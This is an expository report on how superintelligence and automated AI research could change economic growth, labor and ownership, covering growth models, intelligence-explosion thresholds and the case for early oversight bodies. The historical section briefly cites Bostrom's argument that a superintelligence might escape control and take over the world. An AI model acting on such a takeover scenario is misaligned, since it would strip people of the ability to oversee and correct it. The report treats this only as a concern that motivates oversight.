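# How superintelligence could transform economies and societies, and the case for building oversight institutions early

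## What superintelligence means and how early oversight came to be proposed

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. No such system exists in December 2026, but economists, AI companies and governments have begun to ask how one would affect growth, wages, ownership and political power. Some of them argue that public bodies able to inspect and restrict AI development should exist before superintelligence arrives. That argument is about sixty years old and draws on both the economics of automation and worries about controlling dangerous machines. Writers in the two fields sometimes use the same words to mean different things.

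### AGI, transformative AI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is less capable than superintelligence. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, define AGI as AI that can do every cognitive task at least as well as a skilled person. An AGI would match a competent lawyer, chemist and accountant at once, whereas a superintelligence would far exceed the best of each. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the word common, defined it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in "virtually all domains of interest", so a program that beats everyone only at chess does not qualify.

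The term "transformative AI" refers to an AI's consequences rather than its abilities. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), written for the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy Project, defines it roughly as AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Karnofsky's definition includes a system that can analyze the scientific literature, generate new hypotheses and design experiments to test them, if technology then speeds up as much as it did in the Industrial Revolution. The same system might be hopeless at negotiating a contract or managing a hospital, in which case it would be neither a superintelligence nor even an AGI. Conversely, a superintelligence would not be transformative while it stayed in the laboratory.

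Economists tend to define "transformative AI" more narrowly. Trammell and Korinek reserve the term for AI that makes machines a close enough substitute for human labor that capital can drive growth on its own. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) defines it more strictly still, as AI that could do every economically valuable task better than people and so automate human labor completely. Karnofsky's research system would not meet that last definition. Two forecasters who give different dates for transformative AI may therefore disagree only about what the term means.

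*The Economics of p(doom)* notes that some researchers think AGI is already here. As of December 2026, AI systems can do a wide range of skilled cognitive work, from handling language to scientific discovery, but robotics, which would extend these abilities to physical work, has advanced more slowly. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, therefore treat management, professional, sales and office jobs as directly exposed to AI, but not the jobs of electricians and construction workers. (They used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, as a research and writing assistant on the paper.) They call the effects on the labor market relatively muted so far, although measured use of AI has grown rapidly. In August 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported no widespread displacement of workers, but it found that an employment gap for young workers, which it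 links to AI, had widened to 19%. Korinek and colleagues point out that muted effects are consistent both with AI's economic impact staying small and with the very start of an extreme change.

### Steady growth and a steady labor share

The Industrial Revolution serves as the yardstick because it changed the rate at which economies grow. Growth rates are easier to grasp as doubling times. If output grows by a fraction *g* each year, it doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. An economy growing at 2% a year therefore doubles in 35 years, while one growing at 15% doubles in about five. Over those 35 years, the faster economy's output grows to more than 130 times its starting level. The 15% figure comes from the most extreme of three scenarios in which Korinek and colleagues trace the US economy to 2030, and they attach no probability to it.

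Explosive growth is growth whose rate keeps rising, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. Growth at a constant rate, even 15% a year, is only exponential. Writers on AI sometimes conflate the two, but claims about each need quite different evidence.

In 1957 the economist Nicholas Kaldor identified two regularities in industrial economies, and Trammell and Korinek ask under what conditions AI would break them. First, output per person grows at a roughly constant rate over the long run. In the developed world, technology that raises labor productivity has improved by about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution. Second, the labor share, which is the part of national income that goes to people for their work rather than to owners of capital, stays roughly constant. It is now about 60% in the United States.

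The word "approximately" is used loosely in that second case. According to official figures in *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), the US labor share fell from 67.8% to 58.4% between 1987 and 2019, a drop of more than nine percentage points in 32 years. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, it falls by fifteen points, to 45%, by 2030. A transformation would therefore make an existing slow decline much faster.

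Trammell and Korinek observe that constant exponential growth looks like a recent anomaly when viewed over a longer stretch of history. The world's growth rate clearly rose when industrialization began, and they see no reason to insist that it cannot rise again. This is a fair argument against treating 2% growth as a ceiling, but it gives no reason to expect a rise at any particular time.

Workers have kept their share of income as machines multiplied, and the usual explanation is that machines and workers have been complements. Two inputs are complements if the scarcer one holds output back, and substitutes if more of one can replace the other. Firms can build more machines as the economy grows, but not more workers. As long as machines are of little use without people, labor stays scarce and its pay rises along with output. AI that made machines good substitutes for people would remove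 that protection. But a single essential task that no machine can yet do could still limit total output, however cheap all the other tasks became. Economists call such a task a weak link, and much of the disagreement about AI and growth concerns how many there are and how long they will last.

### What counts as an oversight institution

In this report, an oversight institution is a standing body outside the developers that can obtain information about AI development, check it against requirements and act on what it finds. A nuclear safety regulator does this for power stations. Its inspectors enter the site, compare what they see with the terms of the license and, if necessary, have the reactor shut down. A body that lacks any of these powers is not an oversight institution. An office that can only publish reports is a research institute, and one that must rely on whatever developers choose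 to send it cannot properly check their compliance.

A law may create an oversight institution but is not one itself. A parliament can ban a dangerous kind of AI development and still have no way to find out that it is happening. A company's safety policy may contain the same tests and limits that a regulator would impose, but the company writes the policy, judges its own compliance and can change the policy when a rival pulls ahead.

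Welfare programs are different again, because they deal with the effects of AI once those effects have reached people. Korinek and colleagues mention worker retraining and new forms of insurance and income support as possible responses if AI displaces many workers. An office that pays unemployment benefit has to know who lost a job, but it doesn't need to know anything about the AI system that took the job over. A country could need an oversight body, welfare programs or both, depending on whether the danger lies in the AI systems, in how the income from them is distributed, or in both.

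### From Good's machine to "We Must Act Now"

People have wanted to put thinking machines under public authority for about as long as they have seriously expected such machines. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, I. J. Good (1962), a British statistician who had worked with the computing pioneer Alan Turing, predicted that a machine with the mind of a great scientist could design a larger and cheaper successor, and that an explosive development in science would follow. He also expected unemployment, because the robots designed by such machines would be so efficient. He thought there should sooner or later be only one of these machines, "under the control of the United Nations", since several might come into conflict. His guess for the date was 1978.

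A few years later, in *Speculations concerning the first ultraintelligent machine*, Good (1966) gave the idea the form people still cite. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", a phrase that now means accelerating AI progress that comes from AI systems doing AI research. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell its makers how to keep it under control, a condition that later quotations often omit.

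This reasoning has a gap. Even if a machine can design a better one, an intelligence explosion may not follow, because the difficulty of finding each further improvement might grow faster than the machines' skill. Economists who model automated research now disagree on this point. Good was also wrong about the timing. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century, and *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970) suggested founding an association to deal with the dangers. If that association had employed inspectors, they would have had no machine worth inspecting for decades. This is a real drawback of creating institutions early, and their advocates seldom consider it.

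Bostrom's book revived the concern in 2014 by arguing that a superintelligence would be difficult to control and might take over the world in pursuit of its goals. In *Machine intelligence, part 2* (2015), Sam Altman, who soon afterwards helped to found the AI company OpenAI, called on the US government and all others to regulate the development of superhuman machine intelligence, although he believed it was probably still decades away. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) asked in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* which considerations should carry extra weight in long-term policy if such a technology is possible. In May 2023, Altman and two colleagues proposed an international authority for the most powerful AI projects, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*.

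These writers were mainly concerned with safety. Mainstream economists took up the subject later and for different reasons. On July 13, 2026, a group of them released a statement titled *We Must Act Now* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). The organizers were Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, who was on leave at Anthropic, and Tom Cunningham of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems.

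Their text is four sentences long and makes three claims:

- AI may become radically more powerful within ten years.
- This could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. The risks include job losses on a large scale, and the opportunities include major gains in living standards.
- Economists, policymakers and technology leaders must act now. They need to study how transformative AI would change the economy, and to set up the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would steer AI toward complementing humans and benefiting society.

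More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, had signed by the day of release. Two days later, close to 2,000 people had signed, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). The signatories came from both the political left (Paul Krugman) and the right (Niall Ferguson, Tyler Cowen). They also included the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic (Lichtenberg, 2026).

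Axios attributed this breadth to a text that the organizers had kept "tight and vague", and the description is accurate. The signatories give no probability for any of it and do not mention superintelligence. They name no institution and do not say what powers one should have, whether it should be national or international, or what event should set it to work. "Institutions" might mean an inspectorate for AI laboratories or a better system of unemployment insurance.

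Some of the signatories added comments on the day, and they asked for different things. Agrawal wanted people to redesign their political and economic systems, Daron Acemoglu of MIT wanted to redirect AI itself for the benefit of workers, and Cunningham wanted a coordinated effort to bring clarity to a confusing situation. A large research program would do much to meet Cunningham's request but very little to meet Acemoglu's. Acemoglu signed even though his published estimate of AI's economic effect is slightly below the most modest scenario of Korinek and colleagues, in which AI adds 1.6% to US output by 2030, so signing evidently does not require expecting anything like an industrial revolution soon. The list of names is good evidence that economists now take the possibility seriously, but weak evidence about how large or how near the change is. It also does not settle whether acting early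 is wise, and the economist John Cochrane flatly denied that it is.

### The questions that remain

Superintelligence could leave economic growth near 2% a year, raise it to 15%, or make it explosive, and each outcome calls for a different degree of urgency. If machines come to do most work, it will matter a great deal who owns them and receives the income, and whether governments and firms that need fewer people will still have reason to heed the public.

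Oversight is hard to time because a technology is easy to steer before anyone knows its effects but hard to steer once they are clear. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma. People who want oversight first fear lock-in, a situation that becomes very hard to reverse once it sets in. Their critics fear that officials will write rules in ignorance and never repeal them. Lawmakers who choose to act early could use a compute threshold, so that the rules apply only to models whose training takes more than a stated amount of computation. They could also delay the heavier duties by writing triggers, which are conditions fixed in advance that bring a stated duty or restriction into force when AI meets them.

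## How machines that do the work and the research could speed up growth

AI could speed up growth by producing goods and services, or by doing the research that makes production more efficient. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would raise the growth rate dramatically under almost any standard assumptions. They are less sure about automating research, which could lead to the most extreme acceleration in their survey or to a modest one, depending on quantities that nobody has yet measured well.

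### When machines can replace workers

A haulage firm with ten drivers gains a lot from its tenth truck and very little from its eleventh. A whole economy has more room to adjust, but it runs into the same problem if it adds only machinery. Suppose that, with a fixed workforce, output rises with the cube root of the amount of machinery, so eight times as much machinery produces twice as much output. The economy starts with one unit of machinery, which produces one unit of output a year. People save and invest a quarter of output, and 5% of the machinery wears out each year. At the start, investment adds 0.25 units of machinery a year and wear removes 0.05. Once the economy has eight units, output is 2, investment adds 0.5 and wear removes 0.4. At about eleven units the two amounts are equal and growth stops. If people saved a larger share of output, growth would still stop, but later and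 at a higher level.

Economies have kept growing because technology has made each worker about 2% more productive every year. This has much the same effect as adding 2% more workers each year, so capital can grow at that pace too without a shortage of workers to operate it.

Now suppose a machine can do anything a worker can. Trammell and Korinek write the extreme case as *Y* = *AK* + *BL*, where *Y* is output, *K* is the number of machines, *L* is the number of workers, and *A* and *B* are what each machine and each worker produces in a year. Because the two terms are added, an extra machine raises output by *A* however few workers there are.

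Suppose the rates of saving and wear stay the same, and each unit of capital yields 0.8 units of output a year. People invest a quarter of that output, which adds 0.2 units of new capital, while 0.05 units wear out. Capital therefore keeps growing by 15% a year, because the thousandth machine is as productive as the first. Growth is somewhat faster at first because workers' output also funds some investment, but that contribution shrinks to almost nothing as machines multiply, and so does the labor share. Output would double about every five years with no improvement in technology. The 15% comes from the numbers chosen for this example, so it doesn't support the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, which happens to have the same growth rate.

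Better machines would make growth explosive. If *A* rises by 2% a year, it reaches 1.6 after 35 years, when capital is growing by 35% a year. Firms would have good reason to seek such improvements, because a shortage of workers would no longer limit the gains.

People might respond to sudden wealth by saving less. In the example, if *A* stayed at 0.8 and the saving rate fell from 25% to 10%, growth would fall from 15% to 3%. Trammell and Korinek show that lower saving cannot stop the acceleration if *A* keeps rising, unless people become less and less willing to postpone consumption as they grow richer. Saving may not fall at all, because people who live mainly on income from capital today save more than people who live on wages, and automation would shift income towards them. In some other models, however, retirees own most of the capital and prefer to spend it.

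Growth could speed up if machines built other machines, even while people were still needed to produce consumer goods. If capital's contribution to consumer goods follows the same cube-root rule, consumption grows a third as fast as capital, or 5% a year when capital grows by 15%. Trammell and Korinek regard this as a special case. If machines and people are stronger complements in making consumer goods than the rule implies, consumption can grow only as fast as technology makes workers more productive, however many machines there are.

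The machines also don't have to be cheap at the start. Following an argument by the economist Robin Hanson, Trammell and Korinek suppose that a machine able to do all human work exists but costs too much to be worth building. Technology raises wages over time while the machine's cost, measured in goods, stays the same, so the machine eventually becomes cheaper than human workers. They conclude that rapid growth will probably come at some point, even if current economic data show no sign of it. But if a machine costs sixteen times too much and wages grow by 2% a year, it will take about 140 years to become competitive. Forecasts of full automation in the near future therefore depend on machines becoming much more capable for their price.

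### Land and natural resources

Machines need land, metals and energy, and nobody can manufacture more land. If output requires a resource that is fixed in supply and has no substitute, growth will eventually stop, even in a fully automated economy. Trammell and Korinek accept this but doubt that resource limits will stop growth soon. Natural resources earn less than 5% of income, and their share is not noticeably rising. Sunlight delivers energy to the earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as people use it. The "rare-earth" metals in electronics are common at low concentrations throughout the earth's crust, so miners can extract more if they have enough energy.

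Trammell and Korinek therefore concentrate on a milder case, in which resources slow growth without stopping it and always earn the same share of income. In this case, reinvestment amplifies the gains from better technology. Suppose better technology directly raises output by 1%. Capital earns about a third of income today, so when the stock of capital catches up with the higher output, it adds another third of a percent. That extra output pays for more capital, which adds a ninth of a percent, and so on. The total comes to 1.5%.

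In a fully automated economy with a 5% resource share, machines earn the other 95%. The same 1% improvement then brings a second gain of 0.95%, a third of about 0.90%, and so on, for a total of 20%. If technology improves by 1% a year, long-run growth is 20% a year instead of 1.5%. This growth is very fast but not explosive, unless technological progress speeds up.

The multiplier of 20 assumes that resource owners receive 5% of income. That share would rise if machines multiplied faster than engineers could find substitutes for copper or building land. At 20% the multiplier would be 5, and at 50% it would be 2. Trammell and Korinek point out that other inputs replace energy poorly in the short run but better over longer periods. They also suspect that the resource share has stayed low only because people keep finding ways to use resources more efficiently. Limited resources are therefore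 a good reason to expect an automated boom to slow eventually, but give little reason to think it would never begin.

### Why research gets harder

In the long run, growth depends on how fast technology improves. The number of researchers has risen greatly over the past century, yet technology in the leading economies has kept improving at roughly the same rate. The usual explanation is that researchers find the easy ideas first, so each new advance takes more work.

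A simple equation describes this: d*S*/d*t* = *S*^(1−*b*). Here *S* is the level of some technology, such as AI software, d*S*/d*t* is the speed at which it improves, and *b* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by *S* gives a growth rate of *S*^(−*b*), and there are three cases:

- **If *b* is negative**, earlier discoveries make later ones easier. With *b* = −1, the growth rate doubles whenever *S* doubles, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. In the equation, *S* becomes infinite at a definite date.
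- **If *b* is zero**, the growth rate stays constant and growth is exponential.
- **If *b* is positive**, the growth rate falls as the technology improves. With *b* = 1, it halves whenever *S* doubles, so *S* rises by the same amount each year.

Measured values of *b* are generally positive, so this equation implies that progress slows as software improves. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion does not account for this. But the equation holds research effort constant. If AI does all the research, better software lets the same computers do more of it, and effort rises in proportion to *S*. The growth rate then becomes *S*^(1−*b*), and progress accelerates if *b* is below 1. If AI can do only a share *f* of the research tasks, the growth rate becomes *S*^(*f*−*b*), and progress accelerates only if *f* is greater than *b*.

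*b* varies widely between fields. For the economy as a whole, Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that implies a *b* of about 3. At that value, automated research cannot sustain even exponential growth if people must still produce the goods and the population is constant. If the population grew by 1% a year, automating research would raise long-run technology growth only from about 0.33% to 0.5% a year. In semiconductors, *b* is about 0.2, because chip efficiency doubled roughly every 18 months while the research workforce grew only a fifth as fast.

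A sudden supply of artificial researchers could cause a burst of progress even where long-run growth barely changes. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world, if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain. Their combined capacity had been doubling about every ten months. A burst of research on that scale might last long enough to produce machines that could also automate production, which would keep growth high.

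In some theories, extra researchers make little difference. Some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, so technology may have a maximum speed of improvement however many researchers work on it. In other models, faster progress leads firms to invest less, because rivals overtake their inventions sooner and leave them less time to profit. Trammell and Korinek describe one such model in which partial automation of research reduces growth. The argument about profit seems weaker for AI software, because a developer can use an improvement in its own research before any rival sees it. The need to run some experiments in sequence applies to AI as much as to other fields.

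### Adding up the feedback loops

Production and research also reinforce each other. Higher output pays for more computers, computers do research, and the results raise output again. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine these loops in a single model and derive a condition for explosive growth:

fY + fS/bS + fH/bH + fA/((1 − a)bA) > 1

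Each *f* is the share of tasks that AI has taken over from people in one activity: the production of goods and services (Y), software research (S), hardware research (H) or research on all other technology (A). Each *b* is the strength of diminishing returns in one kind of research, and 1 − *a* is the labor share.

To see where the condition comes from, suppose that the economy's effective computing power rises by 1%. This quantity depends on the number of computers, the quality of the hardware and the efficiency of the software. The increase has four effects:

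- AI produces more goods. Once investment has caught up, output and the stock of computers are both higher by fY percent.
- Software research effort rises by fS percent. Because ideas get harder to find, software ends up better by fS/bS percent.
- In the same way, hardware ends up better by fH/bH percent.
- Other technology improves by fA/bA percent. This raises output, and people reinvest part of the gain, so the final effect on the number of computers is larger. Dividing by the labor share accounts for the reinvestment.

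All four effects add to effective computing power. If together they add more than the initial 1%, each increase produces a larger one, and growth accelerates. If they add only half a percent, the next round adds a quarter of a percent, and the effect dies away.

With Davidson and colleagues' values for *b* and a labor share of 0.6, full automation of each activity would add the following amounts to the left-hand side of the condition:

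| Activity | Diminishing returns (*b*) | Contribution if fully automated |
|---|---|---|
| Production of goods and services | none | 1 |
| Software research | 1 | 1 |
| Hardware research | 0.2 | 5 |
| Research on other technology | 3.1 | 0.54 |

The contributions add up to 7.54. If AI did the same share of tasks in every activity, that share would have to exceed 1/7.54, or about 13%, for growth to become explosive. If AI did only software and hardware research, the threshold would be 1/6, or about 17%. For hardware research alone, it would be 20%. Fully automating software research alone brings the total to exactly 1, the borderline between accelerating and fading growth. Fully automating only research on other technology leaves the total well below 1.

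These thresholds are low mainly because hardware supplies about two-thirds of the total. The bH value of 0.2 reflects how quickly computer chips have improved. Trammell and Korinek warn that a calculation of this kind assumes chip designers gained nothing from discoveries in other industries. If they did gain, hardware research is harder than the estimate implies. Doubling bH to 0.4 would raise the threshold for hardware alone from 20% to 40%, and the threshold for equal automation everywhere from 13% to about 20%.

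Passing a threshold also does not mean that growth will soon speed up dramatically. If AI did 14% of the tasks in every activity, each round of feedback would be only about 6% larger than the one before, and the acceleration could go unnoticed for a long time. The condition assumes that no single bottleneck holds back growth. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough.

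A simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress estimates how quickly growth might explode. It assumes that AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in the other activities. Output and the other quantities in the model then become infinite within six years. The result depends on that level of automation, which does not yet exist, so it is not a forecast that growth will explode by 2032.

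The simulation also starts close to the threshold for explosive growth. In the condition, software research contributes 1 to the total and the 5% of automation elsewhere adds about 0.33, most of it from hardware. If diminishing returns in software were stronger, with bS at 1.5 instead of 1, the total would fall to 0.99 and growth would not explode. Whether an almost fully automated AI laboratory could set off explosive growth therefore depends heavily on the value of bS.

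### How uncertain the software estimate is

Researchers usually report the inverse of this number, 1/bS, which they call the "returns to research" *r*. If *r* is above 1, fully automated software research accelerates on its own. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. Its co-authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. The central estimates favor an explosion, but the ranges around them are wide. In two of the three subfields, the 90% range extends below 1, to 0.73 in one and 0.38 in the other.

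Chan and colleagues calculate what would happen if the central estimates held and nothing else slowed progress. Software improvements currently double the efficiency of AI training about every four and a half months. After full automation, each doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before. The first nine doublings would take about 17 months, by which time progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

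This timetable is less certain than it looks, because the averages behind it imply that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. Most growth models assume that it less than doubles the speed, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If doubling the number of researchers had half as strong an effect, and ideas also became harder to find at half the rate, *r* would be the same, but the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months.

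Chan and colleagues list several reasons why estimates of *r* could be wrong. The data come from years when developers were rapidly buying more computing power, so some of the progress that analysts credit to better software may have required that extra power. In that case, *r* would be lower once computing power stopped growing. The estimates also measure how efficiently developers train models, whereas the number of automated researchers depends more directly on how much computing power the finished models need to run. Analysts measure the number of researchers crudely, by counting the people who publish papers in a field. But most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them could raise *r*.

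Another problem is that *r* combines two kinds of progress, which Tadepalli (2026) separates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Efficiency is the amount of research that a given computer can do on tasks AI can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. In the standard model, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than one of the field's leading figures. Tadepalli finds this implausible and instead assumes that research requires many different tasks, each of which can hold back the others.

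On that assumption, an intelligence explosion driven by software alone requires both kinds of progress to be fast enough. Greater efficiency alone would produce a huge workforce that kept waiting for people to do the remaining tasks. Greater capability alone would spread the same computing power over more and more tasks. Tadepalli estimates the return to each kind of progress, and both must exceed 1:

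- For capability, the estimate is 3.45, with a 95% range from 0.60 to 8.22.
- For efficiency, it is 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52.

An explosion occurs in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. This figure is better read as a measure of ignorance than as a probability, because the model leaves out the computing power that developers need for experiments and for training new models. The more useful finding is that researchers should measure the speed of efficiency progress, because the results depend heavily on it. No explosion occurs in the fifth of simulations with the slowest progress, but one occurs in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of this speed differ by a factor of ten.

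In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) look for signs that acceleration has already begun. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. On past trends, algorithms must become about 15% more efficient to raise the score by one point. They assume that *r* is about 1, so a 15% gain in efficiency takes 15% more research. Without extra people or computers, a one-point improvement therefore leads to another only if it makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

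The improvement so far appears to be smaller. When Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies found no clear productivity gain from AI in engineering work. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, so the true gain is probably smaller still. They conclude that AI progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration, although the feedback seems to be growing stronger.

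That conclusion also depends on how fast software improves. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but one estimate they cite is tenfold. A tenfold rate would roughly double *r* and lower the threshold from 15% to about 7%, below the 9% gain they calculate, so it could reverse their finding. The same uncertainty splits Tadepalli's simulations almost evenly.

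Automation inside the laboratories is increasing. Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic on the share of its research and development that AI carries out by itself while people supervise only in broad terms. That share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. The 26% is not directly comparable with the 17% threshold, because it comes from one company and a count of completed work does not show how much the remaining work limits progress. The threshold also requires equal automation of hardware research.

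The agreement among these papers is less impressive than it looks, because they build on much the same equation and share several authors. Korinek co-wrote both *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* and the paper by Chan and colleagues. Better data from inside AI companies would help more than another economic model. Cunningham and colleagues most want to know how fast algorithms are improving and how companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI labor.

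### How long each round of improvement takes

The equations above treat improvement as continuous, but AI developers improve their systems in rounds. They design a model, train it, test it and use it to help develop the next one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that the length of these rounds determines whether progress can become infinite at a definite date, as it does in the six-year simulation.

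Ord describes an example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which AI systems doing research take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. At this rate, infinitely many doublings would occur within four years. But if each round of research took at least three months, for example, at most 24 rounds would fit into six years. Each round can improve AI by only a finite amount, so the total improvement would also be finite, however large the individual improvements became.

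Training a leading AI model can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, although developers can also improve an existing model without training a new one. Hardware improvements usually take years of construction and manufacturing. In Davidson and colleagues' model, hardware has the largest part in the thresholds for explosive growth, so the feedback loops that contribute most to that growth are also among the slowest.

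Explosive growth is still possible. In Ord's model, the growth rate can keep rising even when every round takes the same time, and the result can be far faster than exponential growth. Ord also doubts that anyone in the field expects real capabilities to become infinite. A model that predicts infinite capabilities at some point must stop describing reality before that point, but progress could be enormous by the time it does.

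Davidson and colleagues model AI that does research as well as a person and becomes cheaper to run. Ord points out that the number of researchers explodes in such a model, but they don't have to become more intelligent. Ord regards this as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent whenever that brought greater gains. Economists have no agreed way to measure intelligence, so they have made much less progress in modeling superintelligence than in modeling a very large number of human-level researchers.

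Faster AI research might also do little for the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help AI improve algorithms from the broad abilities that most jobs require. An AI system can test a new algorithm on a computer and quickly find out whether it works, but many jobs provide no such test. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow abilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term. Mathematics, software and computational chemistry could then advance very quickly while work that is harder to check changed slowly.

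## Bottlenecks, scenarios and the evidence on size and speed

Very fast progress in software and mathematics would not by itself make a country rich. People also need food, housing and care, and if AI does little to speed up the work of providing them, that work could become the weak link that limits total output. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) tries to measure this effect and concludes that AI will accelerate growth, but that weak links could spread the acceleration over many decades.

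### How weak links limit the gains

Suppose a delivery takes 100 minutes, two of which the driver spends planning the route. If a new program plans the route instantly, the delivery takes 98 minutes, so the driver can make about 2% more deliveries. An even better program would save no more time, because the driving would take as long as before.

Jones and Tonetti apply the same reasoning to the whole economy. Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP. If AI made software tasks infinitely productive and nothing else changed, GDP would rise by about 2%. Their general formula for the new level of output, as a multiple of the old one, is:

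(1 / (1 − *s*))^(*σ* / (1 − *σ*))

Here *s* is the share of GDP that goes to the automated tasks. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily more of one task can make up for too little of another. At *σ* = 0.5 the exponent is 1, and the result matches the delivery example. At *σ* = 1 no task is essential, and the gain is infinite.

Jones and Tonetti prefer a *σ* of 0.3, which reduces the gain from unlimited software to less than 1%. They also consider a much larger change, in which AI becomes infinitely productive at half of all paid work, or about a third of GDP. With *σ* at 0.3, output rises by less than a fifth. At 0.5 it rises by half, and at 0.75 it more than triples. The effect therefore depends heavily on *σ*, which nobody can observe directly.

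The evidence for a low *σ* comes partly from studies of how easily firms replace labor with capital. The average in one review of many such studies is 0.3, and some recent estimates are between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper limits for *σ*, because firms can also respond to higher wages by automating whole tasks. The share of business income that goes to computers also suggests a low *σ*. It has fallen from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though a chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. We would expect this if other inputs were limiting output. The question isn't settled, however. Korinek and colleagues use a value of 0.5 but note that estimates range from below 1 to above 1.

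The formula also assumes that the output of all other tasks stays the same, but people who lost their work to AI could move into the remaining jobs. Suppose AI took over half of all paid work, and everyone who used to do it moved to the other half and doubled its output. With *σ* still at 0.3, total output would rise by nearly 50% rather than less than 20%. An accountant would need time to retrain as an electrician, so the smaller figure may be more accurate in the first few years and the larger one later.

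### What automation has added since 1950

Jones and Tonetti use historical evidence to examine how much automation contributes to growth. A firm usually replaces a worker with a machine when the machine becomes slightly cheaper, so it gains almost nothing at first. The gains come later, as the machine keeps improving while the worker barely does. They estimate that, in US private business since 1950, machines' productivity at their tasks has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs.

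For this estimate, Jones and Tonetti needed to know when businesses automated each task, which no statistical office records. They used Deep Research, OpenAI's AI research tool, to list at least 100 essential tasks for each industry that people could in principle do, and to estimate what fraction of each task machines performed in each decade. By this measurement, which they themselves call "heroic", the automated share of private business, averaged over all tasks, rose from about a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023.

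They then ask what would have happened if machines had improved just as fast but businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950. Productivity, meaning output from a given amount of labor and capital, would have grown 87% less by 2023. Machines would have become extraordinarily good at the same third of tasks, making those tasks so cheap that further improvement hardly mattered. People would still be doing the other two-thirds at close to their 1950 speed.

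The 87% figure is sensitive to its assumptions, and falls to 57% with *σ* at 0.1. If Deep Research's estimate of the pace of automation is double the true pace, the estimated advantage of machines drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the minimum loss of growth drops almost to zero. Jones and Tonetti describe their numbers as preliminary and plan to repeat the AI exercise many times to check whether the results are consistent. The general finding that growth has come from using machines for more and more tasks is easier to believe than the exact figure.

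### Two projections and the rate that separates them

To model the future, Jones and Tonetti add research, so that automation helps people find new ideas and those ideas lead to more automation. They run this model at two speeds.

In the slower version, machines keep improving at the pace that private business has seen since 1950. Annual growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be without the acceleration.

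In the faster version, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and shortly before 2060 incomes become infinite and the model breaks down. The dates need some caution because this version starts with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual US growth rate.

Neither version explodes if people must always do some essential tasks. Jones and Tonetti suggest running a kindergarten class or rewiring an old building as examples. If 5% of tasks stayed with people forever, unlimited automation of the other 95% would make the economy about 3.6 times as large. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. In the slower version, however, such tasks make no visible difference for the next 75 years.

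The two versions differ in how fast machines take over the work that people still do. In private business, machines have taken over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. In the computer industry, the figure is about 4%. At 1.7% a year, the amount of work left to people halves in about 41 years, and at 4% it halves in about 17. Jones and Tonetti give an approximate formula for the strength of the resulting feedback:

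Φ ≈ (0.5% + 1.43*x*) / 3%

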